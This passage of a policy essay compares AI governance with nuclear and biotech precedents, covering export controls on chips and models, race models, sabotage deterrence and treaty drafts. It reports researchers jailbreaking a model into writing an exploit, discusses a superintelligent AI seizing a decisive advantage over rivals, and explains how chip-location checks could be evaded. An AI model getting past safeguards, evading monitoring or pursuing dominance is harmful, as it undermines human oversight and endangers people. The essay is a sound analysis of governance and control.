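The 2009 panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, but at least nine in ten guests at the 2017 meeting agreed that self-improving systems would need strict controls. The guests were a different and partly self-selected group, so opinion among AI researchers in general probably changed less than this comparison suggests.

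A 90% threshold also favors wording that people can accept for opposite reasons, as two signatories' comments on the capability principle show. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it to mean that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the principle as a scientist, but disliked its suggestion that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He thought this would distract people from job losses and terrorism. Although both men signed the principle, it would not have helped them agree on a rule.

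Principle 22 is the most important one in 2026, because AI now does a growing share of AI research. A company could accept it and still argue that its models are designed to write code and only happen to speed up the development of their successors. The biologists avoided this kind of dispute in their 1974 letter by naming physical procedures.

### Critics and organisers

In *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), the sharpest scholarly criticism, Blue and Hogan object that the public had no say in the agenda or the text of the principles. The institute published the proceedings, and 5,720 people have signed the principles, but signatories could only endorse a finished list. Prominent critics of existing AI systems, such as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini, were absent.

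They also argue that the format helps industry regulate itself. Publicly funded biologists had led the 1975 meeting, whereas many of those behind the 2017 one had money in AI. Berg himself had warned in 2008 that once company scientists dominated a field, it would "simply be too late" for his approach. Even earlier, at a workshop for the 1975 meeting's 25th anniversary, which several of the original organisers attended, participants concluded that commercial interests and polarised opinion had made the old model unsuitable for new technologies.

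The objection about self-regulation is strong because the principles specify no regulator or penalty. But Blue and Hogan go too far when they say that sessions at the meeting dealt with ways around regulation. The session description they quote is about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI.

Blue and Hogan's other main criticism is that the principles promote longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority, and so draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Only five of the 23 principles are listed under longer-term issues, while others cover privacy, liberty and shared prosperity. Those principles are vague, though. The privacy principle, for example, gives people rights over data they generate but does not mention data that others collect about them. Blue and Hogan also treat advanced AI as remote and speculative, which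 was easier to do in 2024 than it is now.

In the organisers' defence, AI had no formal safety rules in 2017, as Gizmodo Australia pointed out at the time, so the principles did not replace anything stricter. The institute believes that meetings of experts from industry and academia improve common understanding, and a small, invited group can work through 23 contested sentences faster than an open one. The institute also calls the principles one of the most influential sets of their kind. Blue and Hogan agree that they shaped later lists, but that does not show that they changed what laboratories do.

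In March 2023 the institute went further and published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It cited the Asilomar principles and complained that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care they required. No leading company announced that it would comply. In 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Requiring public support partly addresses the complaint that experts had been deciding for everybody else.

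### What came with the name

| | Biologists, 1975 | AAAI panel, 2009 | Future of Life Institute, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had work paused first? | Yes, since July 1974 | No | No; the institute asked for a pause six years later |
| Was a specific experiment at issue? | Yes, two named types | No | No, though one principle singles out self-improving systems |
| Did binding rules follow? | Yes, through NIH | No, only research and outreach | No, the principles are voluntary |
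| Did a funder enforce them? | Yes | No | No |

The AI researchers copied the setting, the invited experts and the idea that scientists should think about the consequences of their work before somebody else does it for them. But the biologists had to reach a decision because their research was waiting for rules, and nobody's AI research was. Lewis had found the same with nanotechnology. The AI researchers could produce a report or a set of principles, leave the hard questions open, and go back to work the next day without losing anything.

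Neither meeting should therefore be counted as a failed attempt at a halt. The 2009 panel does support the AI-risk writers on one point, since it shows that most of the eminent researchers who might have led a halt saw no reason for one. By 2015, according to Slate Star Codex, which was sympathetic to the AI-risk writers, the leaders of their movement also thought it foolish to demand bans on AI research.

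The 2009 panel resembles the biologists' first meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, more than their 1975 conference. Both the panel and the 1973 meeting found little evidence for a feared hazard and imposed no restrictions. The biologists asked for a pause only after they could name the experiments they wanted to stop.

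## Could AI be controlled through materials, as nuclear weapons were?

Governments can sometimes restrain work when experts cannot, if the work needs something scarce that inspectors can find and count. The AI-risk writers argued that AI needed no such thing, and this was the only point on which they reasoned directly from the nuclear precedent. Whether they were right depends on the stage of the work.

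### Six tonnes of uranium

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. The IAEA looks for a significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the amount in about 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% (25 ÷ 0.9).

An enrichment plant divides its feed (F) into a product (P) with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, the tails, with less. The total mass and the mass of uranium-235 must both balance, which gives

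F/P = (xp − xt)/(xf − xt),

where xp, xf and xt are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the tails. With 90% product, 0.3% tails and natural uranium at 0.711%, the ratio is

(0.9 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218.

So 27.8 kilograms of product takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium. If the ore is 0.1% uranium, miners must dig up about 6,000 tonnes of rock.

Separation is the harder part. Engineers measure it in separative work units, and this job takes about 5,400 of them. Iran's first-generation centrifuges each supplied a little under one unit a year, so a government would need around 6,000 of them running for a year. About nine tenths of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 20%, the level at which the IAEA starts to call it highly enriched. That is why inspectors care about civilian plants that never go near 90%. Such plants are hard, but not impossible, to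 hide. Iran kept two secret for a time, but outsiders learned of both before either had enriched any uranium.

The 25-kilogram figure is a working convention, though Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake it for the minimum a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8, and Moore estimates that adopting the lower number would mean inspecting about twice as often, which the agency can hardly afford. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* proposes cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. The critics have a good case that inspectors might miss a diversion, but even with the lower uranium figure, a bomb would take about three quarters of a tonne of natural uranium and several hundred centrifuges, so the chokepoint remains.

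Materials also give inspectors time. The IAEA estimates that a government with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, one to three months if the material was still in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months if it was uranium enriched to less than 20%.

### Two terabytes in 27 minutes

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, its weights. A model with one trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a 10-gigabit network link, a copy takes

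(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes.

Model weights can be copied, and this sets them apart from nuclear material more than speed does. Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The IAEA can also stop safeguarding nuclear material once it has been used up or diluted beyond recovery. No inspector could certify that a model's weights were gone, because a single forgotten copy would work as well as the original.

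Joy said in 2000 that anyone can copy an idea, while uranium has to be mined. Model weights can also be copied, but a finished model is only one stage of AI development.

| Stage | Nuclear weapon | Leading AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the method | Most of the physics has been public for decades | Much of it is in published papers, but new methods need experiments on many chips |
| Making the first one | Tonnes of uranium and an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium | Tens of thousands of specialised chips for months |
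| Making another | As much material again | Minutes, and a disk |
| Using it | The material is gone after one explosion | A few dozen chips for one copy, and whole data centres for millions of users |

For nuclear weapons, the second and third stages need the same scarce material, so a government that controls the material controls both stages. Training an AI model can also depend on a scarce input that a government could control, but that control can end as soon as somebody copies the trained model.

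### Why the early writers saw no chokepoint

Yudkowsky's line about wristwatches and dishwashers rested on what computers were like in 2008. They were everywhere, they got cheaper every year, and the same machine could run a payroll or an AI experiment. He still held this view years later, when he said in Horgan's Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he doubted any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous".

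Nobody knew how much computing power AGI would need, either. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky called Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, a red herring for predicting when AI would arrive. This uncertainty was a serious problem for any control on hardware. The IAEA can tell its inspectors to look for 25 kilograms because physicists know roughly how much material a bomb takes, but a regulator in 2008 could not have said whether the dangerous amount of computing power was a warehouse full of machines or one laptop.

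The dual-use objection was weaker, because uranium is dual-use too. But nuclear inspectors had to watch a few hundred sites, whereas controls on general-purpose computers would have covered every office and home.

All this rested on Yudkowsky's belief that insight was scarcer than hardware. He told Horgan he would like to see a kind of Manhattan Project on an island, with pay to rival the top hedge funds, where people could work on AGI without publishing. This fits his belief, since such a project would control ideas rather than hardware.

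His assumption about hardware followed from his judgment about methods. The networks he had compared to alchemy turned out to use enormous amounts of computing power. This reliance on brute force makes the systems hard to understand, but it has also made their developers' work easier to find.

This reasoning was sensible in 2008 and stayed correct for some years. The network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning in 2012 was trained in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, and nobody could have policed computing on that scale.

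### What training came to require

A rough calculation shows how far things have moved. Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Take a model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

A data-centre chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 9,500 years to complete the training run. To finish in 90 days, a company needs some 39,000 of these chips, which draw about as much electricity as a small city. Many current designs lower the figure by using only part of the network for each token, while leading companies raise it by also spending heavily on further training. In either case, training requires a very large building.

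One copy of the model can run on 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which is enough to hold its 2 terabytes of weights. Training takes over a thousand times as many chips, so a control on chips that would stop training might never detect someone running a copy.

The chips also come from very few places. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Uranium, by comparison, is mined on several continents.

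The comparison with uranium is now common among people who want controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI chips have a strategic importance similar to uranium's in the nuclear era, and that nations share an interest in keeping them from terrorists. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.) They write that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade; nine doublings would be about a 500-fold increase.

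Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, though. They are the equipment that turns something common, in this case text and other data, into something dangerous, and they can be reused. Limits on new sales therefore don't affect the chips already installed. But unlike uranium, which has to be mined, chips come from a handful of factories, where someone could record every one.

The AI-risk writers' claim that AI has no material chokepoint was roughly true when they made it, but it is now false for training the most capable models. If restraint requires only one of the three conditions, their argument from the precedents no longer holds.

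### Counting chips, and finding out what they do

Verifying how people use computing power requires knowing where the chips are and what they are computing. Locating them is mainly record-keeping, with some engineering. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and have manufacturers add location checks to the chips' firmware, the software built into the hardware.

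A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but cannot make it look nearer. The method fails if somebody extracts the key, and a chip that stops answering might be in another country or just broken.

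Hendrycks and colleagues count the firmware as a "tame" problem, one with clear criteria for success. They count the rest as "wicked" problems, including enforcing export controls and proving that a company has retired its obsolete chips. Nuclear history supports this division. The IAEA has had good scales and cameras for decades, but its worst failures involved undeclared buildings.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Very nearly the same difficulty led Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants to reject inspection in 1946. The links between chips offer some physical clues, since a large training run needs fast links among thousands of chips, while a company can serve customers from many small groups of them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD 2025) lists these links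 and advanced memory, along with the chips, among the chokepoints worth controlling. But the clues are becoming less reliable, because developers now do much of their training by having many copies of a model attempt tasks and then rewarding the successes, which looks like ordinary use much of the time.

The closest AI equivalent to the consultants' remedy would be a limit on how many chips anyone may link together, whatever their purpose. Compliance would be much easier to check, but the limit would also stop a good deal of harmless work. Treaty proposals that rely on compute have to choose between easier checking and allowing more of that work.

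### June 2026: a control without a material

The US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in June 2026 it extended export controls to AI models. Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer within a country, including to foreigners whom Anthropic employed.

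Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), hundreds of millions of people were using the recalled product. The company added that applying the same standard to its competitors would essentially halt all new releases of leading models.

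The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the result as making a cyber weapon operable and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic was hardly a neutral judge, but outsiders could check this claim by running the other models.

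The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company restored general access to Fable the next day.

The legal basis was shaky. Commerce had often used letters of this kind to block sales of chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that export law has long covered software and source code as well as goods. But nothing had left the country. Anthropic's customers send questions to its servers and receive answers, while the weights stay on the servers. Rozenshtein observes that a control on the weights alone would have affected only the company's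 foreign staff, perhaps including people it needed to fix the fault. Officials had not traditionally counted the use of American software over the internet as an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to change that. An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog adds that Commerce could not easily have put the models on its list of controlled items, because it had scrapped the planned entry for model weights in May 2025.

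Whatever its legal merits, the order stopped public use of the model very quickly, without relying on control of a scarce material. The government only had to know which company held the weights and send it a letter. This is a chokepoint at the running stage, and the AI-risk writers did not foresee it because they pictured AI as a program on somebody's computer rather than as a service that one company would sell from its own data centres.

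However, this was a control on use. The letter did not forbid Anthropic to train another model, and American staff could presumably keep working with these two internally. Cutting off customers does not reduce the main danger for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, which would begin inside a laboratory.

DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, sees these actions as an emerging licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. If so, the United States now has some of the legal tools to halt releases, although it created them hastily and without published standards.

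### Ways around the chips

The strongest objection to relying on hardware is that developers need less and less of it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress increasingly comes from more efficient algorithms and better model designs, and that Chinese laboratories have adapted to the shortage of chips. It accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but they did not prevent DeepSeek from developing highly competitive models.

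If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year, the training run that takes 39,000 chips today would take about 4,300 in two years and fewer than 500 in four, even if the chips themselves did not improve. A bomb, by contrast, needs about as much uranium-235 as it did in 1945. As methods improved, a fixed limit on chips would become less effective each year, and a government would have to keep lowering it until it covered ordinary businesses. Yudkowsky's remark about yesterday's supercomputer was wrong about the first dangerous system if that system needs a giant data centre, but it may be right about much later ones.

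AI might make the computing requirement fall faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a simple economic model. AI systems that do AI research improve the software, which makes them better researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the first effect is stronger, progress could accelerate on the chips that companies already own, and a ban on making new ones would come too late. Researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on computing would slow them even then if it covered existing data centres.

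Published weights are a second way around controls on materials. Several companies, most of them Chinese, release "open-weight" models that anyone can download, and the best of these are some months behind the leading closed models. Khawam (2026) warns in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they release them. A letter like the one Anthropic received would then achieve nothing, because there is no server to switch off. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule controlled the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes as self-defeating. The reason for the exemption was that nobody can usefully restrict the export of a file that is already on the internet. Controls are better applied earlier, while the developer still needs thousands of chips to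 train the model.

Distillation weakens even that. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which takes much less computing than finding out the same things from scratch. The nuclear equivalent would be a country enriching uranium through remote access to another country's plant. But distillation works only while the stronger model is available to answer, so a company can make it harder by restricting access to its best model. If the leading companies stopped improving their models, those who copy them would soon have less to learn. The gap of some months therefore does not mean that the followers would overtake a halted leader within months. Nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress comes from copying the leaders.

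People who study export controls disagree about whether they are worth having, partly because they have different aims. FDD maintains that closing the right chokepoints delays and weakens China's most advanced AI. A 2026 article in Just Security accepts that controls may buy time, but argues that they can no longer decide which country leads, because open weights and worldwide communities of developers spread each advance. Both claims can be true. A delay of a year or two would disappoint a government that wants to stay ahead for good, but delay is the whole purpose of a moratorium, and the biologists' own pause lasted only seven months.

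## Would rival states have accepted limits on AI?

Inspectors can count chips only in countries that let them in, so controls on materials require rival governments to agree. The AI-risk writers had one well-known test case from 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed putting atomic weapons under international control before either had built many, but failed to agree.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

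The two governments disagreed most about who should take the first risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up control of its uranium while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observes that this first important dispute over disarmament was about how controls should relate to eliminating the weapons, rather than the amount of inspection.

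Splitting the process into small steps would have reduced the danger of going first but not eliminated it. American physicists would still have known how to build a bomb after the United States scrapped its stockpile, and Soviet officials could not have taken back what inspectors had learned about their mines and factories.

Baruch made agreement harder by insisting that no country could veto punishment. Acheson thought Moscow would see this as a threat of war, since only war could punish a great power. The Soviet Union would also have had to accept the results of votes it expected to lose. The commission's lopsided vote that December suggests this expectation was right.

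Neither side trusted the other, and Stalin had little reason to hurry into an agreement. The Americans tested two more bombs in the Pacific within weeks of Baruch's speech. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies in the Manhattan Project had supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. He could therefore expect the American monopoly to end soon, and signing would have meant stopping a few years before he had a bomb of his own.

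Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it once had. Dropping Baruch's demand about the veto would probably not have saved the plan. Because the failure had so many causes, it is weak evidence about rivals to whom only some of them apply. Zaidi and Dafoe also found that radical schemes for control can win wide support, even from sceptics, although some of that support is cynical and fades quickly.

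### Shulman: more to gain and harder to arrange

In the conference paper *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute tried to identify how AI differed from nuclear weapons (Shulman 2009). He noted that several authors wanted regulation to slow AI down. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat such regulation, and sometimes cited the spread of nuclear weapons, as More had against Joy. In a 2011 abstract, Shulman and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong developed the comparison and concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

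The first difference concerned military advantage. Shulman and Armstrong worried that an intelligence explosion would speed up all military research at once. If research ran 100 times faster, for example, a country with a six-month lead would make 50 years' worth of progress before its rival began. That might be enough to disarm a nuclear power safely, which no single new generation of weapons is likely to allow. They worried little about drones, because a country that is slightly behind can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

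They thought leads of this length were plausible. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spied on the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. A thief can copy an AI model's weights quickly, but would also need enough chips to run the model on a large scale.

The second difference was that AI might cause a catastrophe during development, before anyone decided to use it as a weapon. Physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they judged this extremely improbable before the first bomb test. Shulman and Armstrong therefore thought history offered little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon because building it might kill everyone.

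An AI accident would threaten all countries, while the benefits of finishing first would go mainly to one, so each would have reason to take more risk than is good for the world. A government could get ahead by running more copies of its AI or running them faster, but then people could no longer supervise the work in detail. The governments least worried about the danger would tend to take the lead.

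Both differences give governments a reason to agree on limits. A country can live with a new nuclear power because deterrence has been fairly stable, but an intelligence explosion anywhere would expose it to both an accident and domination. Shulman and Armstrong saw three obstacles:

- AI brings large economic and humanitarian benefits, so governments would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk before they banned it.
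- Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout each country, because AI research needs only skilled people and hardware.
- Punishment might come too late. Other countries can impose sanctions on a government that builds a bomb in secret, but one that completes a secret intelligence explosion might be able to ignore them.

The second obstacle is smaller now that training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of chips, but the third is as serious as it was in 2011.

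Shulman and Armstrong suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could enforce safety rules on everybody else and take the next steps slowly. However, a country that expects the winner to make the rules has another reason to race. Using lie detection to verify an agreement would be less drastic. A commenter on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, who reports that Shulman had suggested this, doubts that governments would tolerate it.

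Yudkowsky had treated a halt as a strategy that fails unless everyone joins. Shulman acknowledged most of the same difficulties but weighed them against the unusually large benefits of an agreement. He did not conclude that control was hopeless. His argument also covers agreements short of a halt, such as sharing AI's benefits in return for stricter safety rules.

### A model of the race

Shulman and Armstrong's abstract promised a mathematical model of such a race, which they later published with Bostrom. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first AI under these rules:

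- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' safety levels make no difference to this.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

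Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while team B has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.1. A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.5, so the less capable team wins and the chance of disaster is 90%. If B had also chosen 0.5, A would have won and the chance of disaster would have been 50%.

B gains from cutting corners only if it dislikes A enough. B wins at any safety level below 0.2, so the most it can expect from winning is just under 0.2. If it loses, it can expect A's chance of success, 0.5, multiplied by 1 − *e*. The two are equal when *e* is 0.6. If *e* is lower, B would rather lose to A, which is more careful.

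If the teams know each other's capabilities, A can work this out too. It will choose the highest safety level that leaves B no reason to undercut it, which is

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the difference in capability, here 0.3. At full enmity A chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5 it chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, A can afford complete safety and still win.

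Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, must play the averages. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and that win is now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1.

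Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

For a given number of teams, less enmity makes the race safer in every row, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats several others. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

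Unexpectedly, the teams in the model are safest when they do not know their own or each other's capabilities. A weak team has no reason to gamble if it does not know it is behind, and the leader has no reason to hurry without knowing that a rival is close. This is a problem for arms control because inspectors may tell each side how close the other is. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, so they can use what they learn only to race. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Inspections are most likely to do harm if they reveal rivals' capabilities without limiting them.

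The percentages are illustrations, since nobody can measure a real project's μ or *e*. The model also assumes that every team knows how much risk it is taking. If teams disagree about the danger, as AI companies and governments do, a careless team may win because it believes it is being careful.

*IAEA Solution* (2022) models a race with no single, known finish, in which a leader shares some of its technology with a laggard and both hold back from the most dangerous work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a similar bargain. In the model, the bargain can work even if neither side can verify the other's compliance, and it can succeed where simply paying the laggard would fail. Sometimes it works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

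### Bostrom and the American monopoly

Bostrom returned to the 1940s in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* when he considered whether one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. The United States came closest to one between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the bomb. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which summarises the chapter, describes two ways the Americans might have used their monopoly. They could have built up their arsenal and threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike, as Bertrand Russell at times recommended and the mathematician John von Neumann urged. Or they could have used the monopoly to create a world government that alone controlled nuclear weapons. Bostrom saw the Baruch Plan as a gentler version of the second course.

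The United States did neither, but Bostrom argued that an AI in the same position might not hold back. People rarely stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, leaders worry about opponents within their own ranks, and a first strike would have killed enormous numbers of people. A superintelligent machine might be indifferent to risk, have no factions to manage, and be able to disarm every rival without killing anyone. If so, American restraint in the 1940s gives other countries little reason to expect restraint from such a machine or whoever builds it.

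The American nuclear advantage may not have been decisive. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of the chapter, one reader argued that losing a few cities would probably not have defeated the Soviet Union, which had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suspects that the Americans held back mainly because killing millions without the excuse of self-defence was politically unacceptable. If so, whether a lead is decisive also depends on what the leading state is willing to do with it.

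### Deterrence by sabotage

If a lead in AI could be decisive, rivals have a reason to attack before the leader finishes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang based their 2025 deterrence proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction", on this. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. They argued that a country that tried to dominate the world through AI should expect others to sabotage its project, at first with spying and covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if these failed, with strikes on its data centres. They believed the great powers were already in roughly this position. To stabilise it, they wanted governments to make clear how they would escalate and to build large data centres far from cities.

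This requires no signed agreement and very little trust, which is its main attraction after 1946. It may also make a treaty easier to reach, because a country that cannot win the race gives up less by agreeing to stop.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak, however. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can recognise, whereas a government that means to sabotage an AI project must act beforehand, guessing what the project will soon achieve. Governments have not agreed on what separates ordinary training from a bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence also depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, but sabotage works only while data centres are easy to find and damage. Every country therefore has a reason to hide, scatter or fortify them.

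Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War. An attack on a data centre would destroy chips but leave the researchers, their methods and any copies of the model weights stored elsewhere. The attacker would have to be ready to strike again, and each strike on a nuclear power could start a war.

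### Tomasik and the case for cooperation

Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, thought promoting international cooperation was a sensible way to reduce the danger. He expected governments to take over advanced AI once they understood its importance, and feared that hostility between them would lead them to skimp on safety and use AI as a weapon. His remedies included better verification, stronger international institutions and research into how arms races start. He also wanted people to care less about which country won. If neither Americans nor Chinese minded, he wrote, a race would have no point, which corresponds to zero enmity in the racing model.

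A friend of Tomasik's had warned that talking about an AI arms race might start one. Tomasik replied that the idea was already in popular films, and that governments were more likely to cooperate if they considered the problem decades ahead, when they would lose little from a short delay. Bostrom had pointed out that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik answered that they would not share what they learned about building it either, which would slow them all down, so he could not tell whether secrecy made things worse overall. He still suspected that technical work like MIRI's was a better use of money than promoting cooperation.

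He quoted two sceptics at length. Ted Greenwood, an arms control scholar, found in 1986 that no agreement had prevented the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to develop at the time. John McGinnis, a law professor, argued in 2010 that a global ban on AI weapons would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, including that international institutions could not verify it.

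Greenwood's finding is a serious objection to a treaty against new discoveries, but a weaker one to a limit on how far companies scale up methods they already have. Greenwood later thought that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was arguably more significant than earlier agreements, though it stopped only a particular application of known technology. A cap on the size of training runs would also limit a use of known technology, since companies already know how to train larger models.

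The economist James Miller, commenting on Tomasik's post, quoted a passage from his book *Singularity Rising*. In it, an imaginary American president considers letting China and the United States monitor each other, then realises that each would show the other a fake programme and continue the real one in secret. China's real programme in the scenario has only twenty engineers. A project that needed a giant data centre would be much harder to hide, but Miller's worry would apply again if better methods made small projects dangerous.

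### MIRI's draft treaty

The Singularity Institute thought in 2010 that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce, but by 2025, under the name MIRI, it was drafting one. In a talk that August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called for an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research. He cited past arms control agreements as models. The full draft, published in November, would have the United States and China lead a coalition and would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. That limit is less than a hundredth of what it would take to train a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens. The drafters acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

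MIRI's plan resembles Acheson and Lilienthal's more than Baruch's because it aims to make violations visible early. But the Atomic Development Authority would have continued nuclear research, whereas MIRI's plan would stop some AI research entirely. Monitors can look for large clusters of chips. Scher acknowledged that it is much harder to tell whether a few researchers with a small cluster are studying something harmless or finding a cheaper way to build a dangerous system.

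Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object that China would sign such a treaty in order to cheat. They argue that American companies would largely obey it because courts would make them, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. The example supports their case, since Allied inspectors worked in Germany for years and its army still trained secretly in the Soviet Union. The other powers also did little when Hitler openly announced rearmament in 1935, which shows that detecting a violation does not help unless other states will act on it.

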